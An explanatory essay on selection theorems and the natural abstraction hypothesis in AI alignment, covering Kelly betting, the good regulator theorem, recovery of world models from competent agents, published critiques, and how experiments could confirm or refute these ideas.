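# Testing selection theorems and the natural abstraction hypothesis: which experiments could confirm or refute them

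## What do selection theorems and the natural abstraction hypothesis claim?

Selection theorems and the natural abstraction hypothesis both concern what agents and learners have in common when similar forces shape them. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it towards some end, such as a bacterium, a stock trader or a chess program. A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the properties an agent must have, or probably has, if it was selected by a process such as natural selection, neural network training or market competition. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that relatively few high-level variables are enough to summarise the world, that many kinds of learner find the same ones, and that human concepts are among them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people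 want), set out both as research programmes in a series of essays in 2021. He drew on much older results from betting theory, economics and physics.

### The parts of a selection theorem

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth used "selection theorem" to mean any result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. Such a result consists of a selection pressure, a class of environments in which it operates, and a conclusion about the agents it selects.

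A rule for gamblers shows all of them at work. Suppose many bettors face the same biased coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. In every round each bettor may stake any share of her current wealth on heads, at even odds. If she stakes a share f, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds her growth rate settles at the average logarithm of those factors:

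g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

The function peaks at f = 0.2. A bettor who always stakes a fifth of her wealth grows it by about 2% a round in the long run, while one who stakes half loses about 3% a round, even though the odds favour her. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, since each round multiplies the average by 1.2. But that average comes entirely from the few who win every round, and after ten rounds more than 99% of those who stake everything have nothing.

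The general result is the Kelly criterion. Wentworth's *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) states that when agents make sequential, independent bets and can stake up to their total wealth each time, those that maximise expected log wealth at every step achieve the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. The selection pressure is wealth growth, the environments are sequences of independent bets, and the conclusion is that the agents who end up with nearly all the money bet as if they valued its logarithm. Wentworth liked the example because it identifies which agents win out without giving any reason why anyone *should* want to maximise log wealth.

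What gets selected depends on the class of environments as much as on the selection pressure. If each bettor received the same new stake every round and could not bet past winnings, gains would add up instead of compounding, and the all-in bettors would come out ahead.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a population of copies of one AI agent, such as the deployed instances of a model family. In each situation, a copy either completes its assigned task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task, and its users reward one choice or the other. In the paper's model, selection favours the behaviour that maximises the population's long-run growth, much as selection at the betting table favours the Kelly bettor.

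### Mechanisms and criteria

A selection mechanism is the process that does the selecting, such as natural selection or gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts a network's numerical parameters in small steps to reduce its error on some objective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls it the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. Developers and users also discard models that perform badly after release, a slower selection pressure that the paper says could matter more in future.

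A selection criterion is a condition that survivors meet, such as never accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Every selection mechanism has a criterion. In machine learning, engineers write it down as the training objective, whereas in evolution it is implicit. A criterion can also be stated without a mechanism, as in many of the classical results. According to the coherence theorems, for instance, an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility if no other strategy does better than its own in every situation. The proofs don't cover how an agent might come to satisfy that condition.

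Anyone applying such a theorem to a real system therefore has to supply the missing assumptions. Wentworth's *Some Existing Selection Theorems* requires that the space of strategies be rich enough to contain the better strategy and that the selection process be able to find it. Neither is a safe assumption about evolution or gradient descent, which both search by small local steps.

### Type signatures

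A selection theorem's conclusion is about what Wentworth calls the agent's type signature. The phrase comes from programming, where a function's type signature specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction, gives the example of "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which are different functions with the same signature because both take a number and return a number.

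An agent's signature has three parts, which Wentworth calls representation, interfaces and embedding. Representation covers the agent's high-level components and the mathematical objects that represent them, such as a utility function for its goals or a probability distribution for its beliefs. Interfaces cover what passes between those components, and between the agent and its surroundings. Embedding covers how this abstract description relates to the underlying physical system.

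*Understanding Selection Theorems* compares two imaginary cleaning robots to show why the answers matter. Robot A prefers a polished floor until it has polished it, then prefers an unpolished one, so it applies and removes polish forever. It also represents the room only as the pixels its camera currently receives, so if someone holds up a photograph of a different room, it acts as if it were in that room. Robot B has consistent preferences and keeps a memory of its surroundings that doesn't depend on the current view. A designer who keeps the robots that clean best will end up with robots more like B. A different environment might favor a different design. For example, a Pac-Man player can do well using only the current pixels, because the screen shows everything it needs to know.

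Embedding is the hardest of the three, and Wentworth's favourite example of it is a bacterium. Biologists say that *E. coli* gathers information, models its environment and pursues food. As Wentworth explained in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the chemical state of a molecule on the cell's surface tracks whether the sugar concentration has been rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it is falling. Biologists can write equations for all of this, but they lack a principled way to get from the equations to the statement "this part is its model of the world".

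### Behaviour and structure

The Kelly result has a type signature too. The agent has a probability distribution, updates it on observations, and places bets that maximise expected log wealth. But the embedding is only "behavioural equivalence", so a bettor who has memorised "stake a fifth on heads" satisfies the theorem as fully as one who estimates probabilities and computes logarithms.

Selection theorems can reach behavioural conclusions, about what an agent does, or structural ones, about how it is built inside. Most of the early theorems are behavioural. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth (2021) noted that existing results mostly concern optimality (an agent that doesn't behave like the type in question could do better). He named internal structure as the problem of most interest, such as whether evolved agents have separate parts for their world model, their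 goals and their search for a plan. Wentworth's own work on the good regulator theorem, an older result about models inside control systems, does reach a conclusion about an internal model, but only by assuming how the agent's parts connect.

Optimal behaviour can't establish that a system has recognisable internal structure. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described a strategy that would behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with "total noise in the middle".

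Wentworth proposes looking at which optima a real process can reach and keep. An optimum is broad if performance drops little when the agent's parameters change slightly, and robust if it drops little when the environment changes slightly. Natural selection can't reach an excellent design if every slight variant of it dies, and a similar limit applies to gradient descent. Both also work from limited samples of the environment, which should penalise fragile solutions. If broad and robust optima tend to have a certain internal structure, then selection should tend to produce that structure. This claim would be probabilistic, since some ad hoc design without the structure will usually perform just as well.

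*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a more recent, partial result by a different method. It concerns an agent that bets on what it will observe if it takes a given series of actions. The agent's regret is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. Suppose two different histories end in the same observation, but the right bet after one is clearly wrong after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two must bet badly after at least one of them. So an agent with low average regret must have a memory that distinguishes such histories, even if the agent isn't optimal.

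That conclusion is about the inside of an agent, and it comes with numerical bounds. But it constrains only what information the memory holds, not how that information is organized, so an agent that stored its entire history would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only what the bets test. As Nayebi points out, no result of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction its tasks never test.

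### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The second idea starts from the world rather than the agent. Its standard example is a gas in a sealed box, modelled as a huge number of balls bouncing around without friction. A complete description would give the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes six numbers for each of roughly 10²³ molecules in a box of a few litres. Because molecular motion is chaotic, any uncertainty about the starting positions grows until only the quantities that the motion conserves can be predicted. For the box, those are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, and from them the ideal gas law gives the temperature and pressure. An engineer who wants to know how hard the gas will push a piston can work with pressure, volume and temperature, and would gain nothing from knowing the positions of individual molecules.

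In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) Wentworth generalised from cases like this one and split the hypothesis into three sub-claims.

Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems resemble the gas: the information about a system that matters far away from it fits in a summary much smaller than the system itself. "Far away" means separated by many intermediate interactions, each of which adds noise, so the distance can lie in time as well as in space. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. (Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on a sharper mathematical object, the natural latent, to make "summary" precise.)

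Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries. A physicist, a neural network trained to predict the piston, and an engineer from another planet should all track something equivalent to temperature.

Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. This extends the hypothesis well beyond physics, to concepts such as trees, cars and other people.

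A gas is one of the easiest cases for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because we can use conservation laws to work out in advance what the summary should contain. We know of no such laws for "tree", let alone for "money" or "promise", and the hypothesis is interesting mainly to the extent that it covers concepts like these.

Wentworth classed abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims that need real-world tests. He considered convergence more mathematical. Ideally, someone would prove theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments, but experiments would probably have to come first to show what the theorems should be.

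The term "natural abstraction hypothesis" has not always meant the same thing. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's programme, uses the term only for the convergence claim and treats the mathematical account of what the abstractions are as a separate hypothesis. This distinction affects how to interpret evidence for natural abstractions. Matching internal representations in two networks support convergence, but they don't show whether the shared summary is small or whether people use it.

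### How the two ideas meet

Wentworth uses "abstraction" to describe the structure of the world, while selection theorems describe the structure of the systems that selection produces. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth insisted on keeping the two separate, because otherwise it would not be a substantial claim that selection shapes an agent's internal structure to mirror the abstractions in its environment. Wentworth expects that claim to hold, and predicted in 2021 that selection theorems would eventually show that agents evolve to reason with natural abstractions under a fairly broad range of conditions. Such a theorem would explain why learners converge on the same abstractions.

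Nayebi has proved a result of this kind for two agents that face the same family of bets and both have regret close to zero. If each agent's memory is minimal, meaning that it keeps only distinctions that change which bet is clearly right, then the two memories group histories in exactly the same way, and a fixed mapping converts each memory into the other without loss.

A competent agent's memory must keep the useful distinctions, but only the minimality condition excludes everything else, and the theorem doesn't show that training produces minimal memories. What the agents share also depends on the tasks they share. The proof doesn't require their common summary to be small or to reflect what propagates over long distances in the physical world. So a kind of convergence is possible without abstractability.

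*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a rival hypothesis based on that gap. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both need to move fast through water, but their shared shape also depends on a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same sea but have no backbone, and they look nothing like either. Concepts might converge in the same conditional way, with learners arriving at similar abstractions when they have similar data, senses and goals. A change in any of these could break the agreement. One reader objected that nearly all learners face pressure to predict well and to save time and memory, which would make the two hypotheses nearly the same. Much of the dispute is over how much two learners must have in common before their concepts match.

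Selection theorems can be true even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. The Kelly result, for example, would hold even if no two bettors shared any concepts. Selection might also reliably produce agents with world models, but each model might divide up the world in a way that suits only that agent's tasks. The hypothesis could also be true without a selection theorem to explain it, if there were so few workable ways to summarize the world that almost any learning method would find them.

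### Why alignment researchers care

People care about things like trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum fields these things are made of. To act on human values, an AI system has to represent the same things somehow. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a wide range of systems will learn roughly the concepts that people have, and researchers can specify those concepts precisely. Researchers would also have reason to expect recognisable concepts inside a neural network, if they know how to look.

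Wentworth's informal argument for optimism starts from how babies learn words. A baby can learn what "apple" means after seeing an apple and hearing the word once or twice. There are so many possible rules for sorting images into apples and non-apples that learning the right one by elimination would take about two to the power of a million examples, by the rough count Wentworth gave AXRP. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about what sort of thing a word can refer to. Those expectations might come from the structure of the world, or they might be peculiar to human brains, in which case a machine would have no particular reason to share them.

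The stakes are highest for moral concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that an AI system's notion of goodness might agree with ours in very many cases and still diverge from it once a powerful system optimises hard for that notion. This risk is smaller if the notion is natural in the strong sense.

Developers choose a training objective, but not the goals or world model the trained system ends up with. With a good structural selection theorem, they could predict these and know where in the network to look for them. Wentworth predicted in *Selection Theorems* that sufficiently good theorems would get the field most of the way through the hardest parts of alignment.

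In 2021, Wentworth wrote of the natural abstraction hypothesis that "we lack even the tools required to test it." Two tools were missing. The first was a practical way to compute, from a detailed simulation, what information about a system survives at a distance, since the brute-force calculation was intractable. The second was an efficient way to tell whether a trained system had learned a given abstraction. Wentworth hoped to end up with a kind of thermometer for abstractions, which could be pointed at any environment and return the abstractions in it in a standard form. The final test would be to point it at the real world and see whether people recognised the results.

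## How can evidence bear on a theorem or on so broad a hypothesis?

Data can't refute a proved theorem. If a trader follows the Kelly rule and loses most of her money, the proof is still valid, and probably the market wasn't a series of independent bets or she misjudged the odds. An experiment on a selection theorem therefore tests whether the theorem describes a particular system. The natural abstraction hypothesis has no proof, so data could refute it in principle, but its wording is loose enough that a determined defender can reconcile it with almost any result.

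### What a test can hit

To apply a theorem, researchers assume that a system meets the theorem's conditions. They also need bridging assumptions, which link the theory's terms to things they can measure. Then they look for the property that the theorem predicts. A surprising result could come from a mistake at any of these steps.

Suppose a few hundred trading programs bet on the coin from the Kelly example, which supposedly lands heads 60% of the time. The programs that stake 20% of their wealth each round should end up richest, but the researchers find that the richest stake 40% of their account balance. Perhaps the coin lands heads 70% of the time, which would make 40% the right stake. Or perhaps the programs' account balances understate their wealth. If each program keeps half its money elsewhere, 40% of its balance is 20% of its wealth, as predicted.

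The researchers may also have stopped too early. The Kelly result is about the long run, and luck matters for a long time. After 100 tosses of the 60% coin, a bettor who stakes only a tenth of her wealth each time is ahead of the Kelly bettor in about 30% of cases, and after 1,000 tosses in about 6%.

A successful prediction can also mislead. The surviving programs might stake a fifth because their programmers had all read about the Kelly criterion, rather than because of selection. To rule that out, the researchers would have to know how much the programs in the starting population staked.

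With neural networks, the bridging assumptions are especially easy to get wrong. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The experimenters used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact off a network's internal activity. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes trained to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's were 99% accurate. The network had a simple representation of the board, but in terms of "mine" and "yours", so the first result alone might have wrongly suggested that it had none.

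### Breaking a selection theorem

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, described how one might try to break a selection theorem, much as scientists try to falsify a model. Shimi was most interested in theorems about internal structure. Because these can establish only that *most* selected agents have the structure, most of the attacks concern proportions.

A theorem about small networks might count all the parameter settings that solve every maze in a set, and show that 95% of them contain a separate internal map. Shimi's attacks on the theorem could then be tested by measurement.

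A selection theorem may not apply to real systems because selection in practice may keep different agents from those in the proof. For example, engineers might stop training once a network solves 90% of the mazes, and networks without maps could be common at that level. Researchers can test this by collecting networks at the real stopping point, counting how many have maps, and measuring how that share changes as they move the stopping point.

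The proof may also sample agents differently from the real process. Even if 95% of all solutions have maps, gradient descent might keep landing in the other 5%, because it starts from particular kinds of random settings and moves in small steps. If the network is small enough, researchers can draw settings at random, keep the ones that solve the mazes, and compare them with networks trained in the usual way. If 95% of the random solutions have maps but only 40% of the trained ones do, the theorem is true of a population that training doesn't produce. In a more extreme case, one process could produce agents that the other never reaches.

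The real mechanism may also differ from the theorem's in ways that greatly change what survives. A proof about plain gradient descent might leave out the randomness of training on small batches, or engineers' habit of training several networks and releasing the best. Researchers can test each omitted factor by switching it on and off. If the share of networks with maps barely changes, leaving that factor out of the proof was harmless.

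Testing a theorem that starts from a selection criterion also requires checking that something in the world enforces the criterion. For example, an agent with inconsistent preferences loses money only if someone offers it bets that exploit them, so an experimenter should count how often such bets come up. Shimi also pointed out that assuming a wider range of environments makes a theorem easier to prove, but a real system is less likely to face them all. The proof is easier because each flaw then hurts performance in at least one environment.

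Shimi had no procedure for the last step, working out what the theorem's conclusion means in the real system, and thought most applications of theorems go wrong there. In the maze example, somebody has to decide which patterns of activity would count as a map, and the Othello result shows how much can depend on such a decision.

### How the natural abstraction hypothesis can escape refutation

The convergence claim is that a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries. "Approximately" doesn't specify how different two summaries may be, and similarity scores need careful calibration before anyone could set a limit. "A wide variety" allows exceptions, so a defender can count any two learners that disagree as exceptions. If learners fail to share a concept, the defender can also conclude that it was not a natural abstraction.

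A critic on LessWrong devised a small game to show the problem. Two programs play on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. Both must be short, and both can see the whole grid, move a cursor and flip colours. Program A scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while Program B scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. The critic expected A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle", even though they have the same senses, environment and limits on size.

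One defender replied that these categories belong to the players' goals and not to the environment, so they were never candidates for natural abstractions. Almost any mismatch could be explained away like this. The defender also argued that if both programs played on one board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. This reply is better because someone could test it by building the game.

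The critic worried that if defenders made an exception for every difference in senses, environment, constraints and goals, the hypothesis would be only that identical systems have identical concepts.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in their internal activity. Researchers have refuted the strong form, which covers all features, by finding that some language models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form covers only some features, so a failure with one feature does not settle whether the others are linear. New models also keep appearing, and old results may not apply to them. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the test data.

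A testable claim of convergence must similarly specify in advance which learners it covers, what data and tasks they are given, how to measure a match, and what score is high enough. Going from "black and white" to "mine and yours" was a real discovery about the Othello network, but if researchers could redefine the concept after every failure, no result could refute the claim.

Wentworth has made one claim that would be harder to defend against contrary evidence. In reply to a comment on the 2021 essay that launched the project, Wentworth granted that values and experience affect which abstractions a mind uses, but only by affecting its choice from a roughly discrete set. On this view, a mind either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, and there is no continuous range of almost-tree concepts in between. If capable learners tracked blends of a gear's speed and temperature in every proportion,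 this version of the hypothesis would be wrong.

### Useful or unique

Another reader of that essay, John Maxwell, proposed separating two hypotheses. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that compact summaries are good enough for a wide range of predictions. The unique abstraction hypothesis adds that each phenomenon has only one natural summary. Maxwell argued that Wentworth's examples from physics support the first, while the existence of competing schools within a single science counts against the second.

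Another reply to Wentworth gave the example of navigators in the Polynesian tradition, who keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island off to the side and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye maps that Western sailors use. Both systems are compact and work, so the example is consistent with the useful hypothesis. It is harder to reconcile with the unique hypothesis, unless the two systems turn out to be different parts of some larger shared summary.

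The useful and unique versions of the hypothesis need different evidence. If two networks each describe a scene in a handful of variables, that supports only the useful version. The unique version also requires a way to translate one description into the other. If two learners had the same data and tasks and predicted equally well, but there was no workable translation between their summaries, that would count heavily against the unique version.

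If predictions kept improving steadily with every added variable, that would be evidence against the useful version of the hypothesis. Maxwell expected diminishing returns but no sharp cutoff. For example, a modeller who already has the ideal gas law can predict a little better by checking for air currents in the box.

The difference matters a great deal for alignment because an AI system that understands the world well will already have our concepts if abstractions are unique. If they are only useful, the system may also have many others, and someone has to check which ones correspond to ours. Maxwell believed only that abstractions are useful but was still optimistic, reasoning that a system with enough concepts would probably have the human ones among them.

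### The 2023 critique

Much of the criticism in *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, concerned the gap between Wentworth's theorems and the claims he drew from them.

Their main example was the telephone theorem, which concerns information passed along a chain, as in the children's game. Far enough along the chain, whatever information about the start remains is passed on almost unchanged. Wentworth had cited the theorem in support of low-dimensional summaries. But the theorem doesn't limit how much information survives, so it also holds for a chain that transmits everything.

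The theorem also describes only the limit of infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing beside the machine, but noise would hide it from an observer in another galaxy. Most of the abstractions people care about are useful at a middle distance, where the theorem doesn't apply. Wentworth accepted both criticisms, admitted he had been overexcited about the first, and later said the finite case had been harder than expected.

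Another disagreement, about the choice of variables, remains unresolved. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If a physicist describes them by their positions, each position reveals which side the other particle is on, so the system contains redundant information. If she describes them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy can vanish, although the particles haven't changed. Wentworth answered that physical locality picks out the right variables, because it makes no sense to mix quantities from distant places. One of the reviewers replied that the centre of mass does mix them and is a perfectly reasonable variable. For now, an experimenter who looks for redundancy has to defend the choice of variables, because a different choice could make it appear or disappear.

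The reviewers also pointed out that the theorems measure information without regard to how a system encodes it. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader without the key. Similarly, two networks could share information in this sense without sharing any concepts that either could use. Wentworth agreed entirely and was already working on the problem.

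Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, while researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already gathering evidence on convergence. Wentworth mentioned some small unpublished experiments on networks that read handwritten digits, and defended the general approach, saying that the aim was to learn the truth quickly, not to build an impressive case, and that people who test half-understood ideas often end up measuring something else. That danger is real, but the way to guard against it is to write down exactly what each measurement stands for, which takes the kind of precision the reviewers wanted.

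The theory has since become more exact. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which agents with different models of the world can, in principle, translate some of their concepts. The paper offers only an intuition for why real systems would use those concepts. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to keep only the smallest variable that links its observations. A system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track whatever it can recover from the remaining inputs. Experiments would have to show whether trained systems do either.

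### How far a result should move belief

Suppose two language models turn out to represent trees in much the same way. Perhaps "tree" is a natural abstraction, or perhaps both models learned from largely the same human writing. Someone who starts out undecided gives each explanation a probability of 0.5. If the match had a probability of 0.9 under the natural abstraction hypothesis and 0.8 under the shared-data explanation, Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis a new probability of

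(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The result fits the hypothesis very well and hardly supports it at all.

Now suppose that the researchers compare two learners with no human-made data in common, say one that sees a simulated forest and one that explores it by touch. This is harder, and a match might have a probability of only 0.6 even if the hypothesis is true. But if shared data was the real reason for the earlier match, the probability might be 0.1. A match then gives

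(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.125 in the first case and 6 in the second. About fifteen independent successes of the weaker kind would equal one of the stronger, but successes from fifteen models trained on the same web text are not independent.

The second experiment is a severe test, meaning that a false claim would probably fail it. Failure would lower the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.31. Failure in the first experiment would lower it to about 0.33, but there was only a 15% chance of that result.

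These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two explanations as the only ones and as mutually exclusive, when both could be partly true. Real numbers would be hard to agree on. Nobody can estimate the chance of a match without knowing which learners should match and how closely, so the calculation is impossible for a vague hypothesis.

### A checklist

A result is much better evidence for a selection theorem's application, or for the natural abstraction hypothesis, if the study behind it has the following:

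- A prediction fixed in advance. For *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a study of language models, the researchers recorded ten hypotheses before scoring the relevant data and then reported what happened to every one. The data supported two and falsified six. Their register was internal, so readers have to trust them about the timing.
- A null baseline, the score that a measurement gives when the effect is absent. Some researchers reported that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions inside a language model. As Lee and colleagues note, that finding lost much of its force when others observed that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.
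- A named rival explanation, with a reason to think it would lead to a different result. For convergence, the obvious rival is shared training data.
- A causal intervention. A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Templeton and colleagues went further with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet: they turned it up, and the model's output shifted towards the bridge.
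- A stated result that would count against the claim. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) defends the view that language models do their reasoning mainly in their internal states and not in the text they write out. It also specifies what could overturn that view: repeated experiments, with computing effort held equal, in which changes to the written text have more effect than matched changes to the internal states.

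## Can a model of the environment be recovered from a capable agent's behaviour?

Selection theorems have made more progress on world models than on most other parts of an agent. Since 2025, several groups have proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks, an observer can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. The idea that competence requires a model is much older, but the best-known paper on it proved much less than its title suggests.

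### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published "Every Good Regulator Of A System Must Be A Model Of That System". A regulator is anything that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. So with the best possible regulator, each state of the system leads to only one outcome. If that regulator also doesn't choose randomly between responses that lead to the same outcome, it has only one response to each state. Conant and Ashby counted any regulator whose response is determined by the system's state as a model of the system.

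A constant response can also count as a model under Conant and Ashby's definition. In a sealed greenhouse where the weather outside can't affect the plants, the best available policy may be for a sprinkler to release the same amount of water every morning. The sprinkler's output is then a constant function of the weather, so the sprinkler meets the definition of a model of the weather.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth criticised this loose definition and a hidden assumption that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which leaves it nothing to work out. If it sees only sensor readings, the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first calculated the probability of each state and then chose a response, though it needn't actually do so.

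Wentworth's repair requires the regulator to store information before the decision it will be used for is specified. Suppose a doctor examines a patient in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who must make a decision in the evening without seeing the patient or the test results. A "yes" or "no" would be enough if the decision were always whether to give antibiotics. But if it could be any decision that depends on the patient's illness, the note has to give the probability of each possible illness, and the shortest such note contains only those probabilities.

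The repaired theorem applies when the regulator decides optimally, receives information in at least two stages, and stores as little as it can between them. The later information must also be able to change the decision problem in enough ways that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's states would require different decisions in at least one case. Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must hold exactly the probabilities of those states, possibly in encoded form.

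This is a strong structural conclusion, but real agents are neither optimal nor perfectly economical. Also, a memory of this kind describes the state a system is in, and may contain no information about how the agent's own actions would change it.

### Betting on a sticky door

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, started instead by assuming that the agent is competent. Their environment has a finite number of states and actions, and each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a list of estimates of these transition probabilities that is accurate to within some margin.

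The agent is goal-conditioned: it receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a series of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest series. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.9, an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 achieves it with probability at least 0.96 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The theorem requires nothing else of the agent, which might be a neural network, a hand-written program or an enormous table.

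To see how choices reveal probabilities, suppose a warehouse robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer gives the robot an either-or goal. It must press a blue or a red button and then push the door ten times. It succeeds with blue if the door opens at most three times, and with red if the door opens more often. The robot can't change the door, so its choice of button is a bet on how many times the door will open.

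The observer repeats the question with every cut-off from zero to ten. The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice in ten pushes and a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so the best robot presses red for cut-offs of zero, one and two, and blue from three upwards. The recovery algorithm subtracts a half from the cut-off where the robot switches and divides the result by the number of pushes, which gives 0.25. With a hundred pushes, the robot switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Doing this for every combination of state, action and next state produces the whole model.

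An imperfect robot might switch in the wrong place, but only if the mistake lowers its chance of success by no more than its failure rate allows. Pressing blue at a cut-off of two would succeed 38% of the time, when the best choice would succeed 62% of the time. That gap is too large for a robot with a failure rate of 0.04. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 could make this mistake, and the observer's estimate would then be 0.15. Longer series of pushes help because the range of cut-offs where such mistakes are allowed grows more slowly than the number of pushes.

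### The error bound

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds two steps to the goal, one to reach the door and push it and one for the result. The button adds one more, so 25 pushes give a depth of 51 and 100 pushes give a depth of 201. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.04, the error is at most about 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Halving this bound takes roughly four times the depth.

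Depth matters more than reliability. At depth 201, even an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.07 in the recovered transition probability. The bound is less useful for rare transitions. If a transition has probability 0.01, an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 at depth 201 gives an error bound of about 0.01, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's model includes the transition.

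A second theorem covers agents that care only about the state immediately after their next action. Suppose a robot has one chance to open a door, and it always pushes instead of pulling. This is optimal if pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 20%, but also if both work 90% of the time or both work 1% of the time. So the robot's behaviour is consistent with any success rate for pushing. Richens and colleagues prove that the same is true of every transition, and hence that an agent with only immediate goals needs no world model in their sense. The greenhouse sprinkler needs no model of the weather for a similar reason, since lacking one never makes it perform worse at its task.

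Many AI systems are "model-free", meaning that their designers train them to act well without building in any component that predicts the environment. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour could come entirely from such systems, because "the world is its own best model". If Richens and colleagues are right, a model-free system that becomes general enough at pursuing longer goals must have learned a model of its environment anyway.

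### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. For each amount, they trained ten agents on different samples.

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so none met the condition under which the theorem's guarantee applies. The recovery still worked, and its average error fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least experience to 0.031 for those with the most. The researchers also measured the greatest depth at which each agent kept its average regret to 0.04. Across agents, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same pattern as in the theorem.

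However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each built an explicit model of its environment by exploring and used it to plan. Because the algorithm was given only the agents' choices, the experiment was a fair test of whether it can extract a model that is known to exist. The experiment couldn't show whether an agent without a built-in model would form one.

The extraction was probably close to perfect. With 20 states and 5 actions, 10,000 steps give an agent about 100 tries at each combination of state and action. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is about the error that remained. Deeper goals also soon stopped helping with the best-trained agents. The error fell from 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. By then the algorithm was probably reproducing the agents' own mistakes.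 The square-root pattern could also have come largely from the way the agents learned, since errors in probabilities estimated by counting shrink with the square root of the amount of data.

A more revealing experiment would use agents trained only by reward, to see whether training ever produces agents this competent without a built-in model.

### Average competence

Requiring a low failure rate on every goal is unrealistic. Nayebi, whose result on memory was discussed earlier, requires only that regret be low on average over a set of test bets, and allows the agent to randomise its choices.

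The proofs rely on the fact that a bad bet lowers an agent's chance of winning more when the odds are further from even. If an event has a 75% chance, an agent with a regret of 0.04 can bet against it at most 6% of the time. If the chance is 51%, the agent can bet against it every time, because winning 49% of the time is only slightly worse than winning 51%. An observer can therefore learn a lot from the agent's bets when the odds are lopsided, but very little when they are nearly even.

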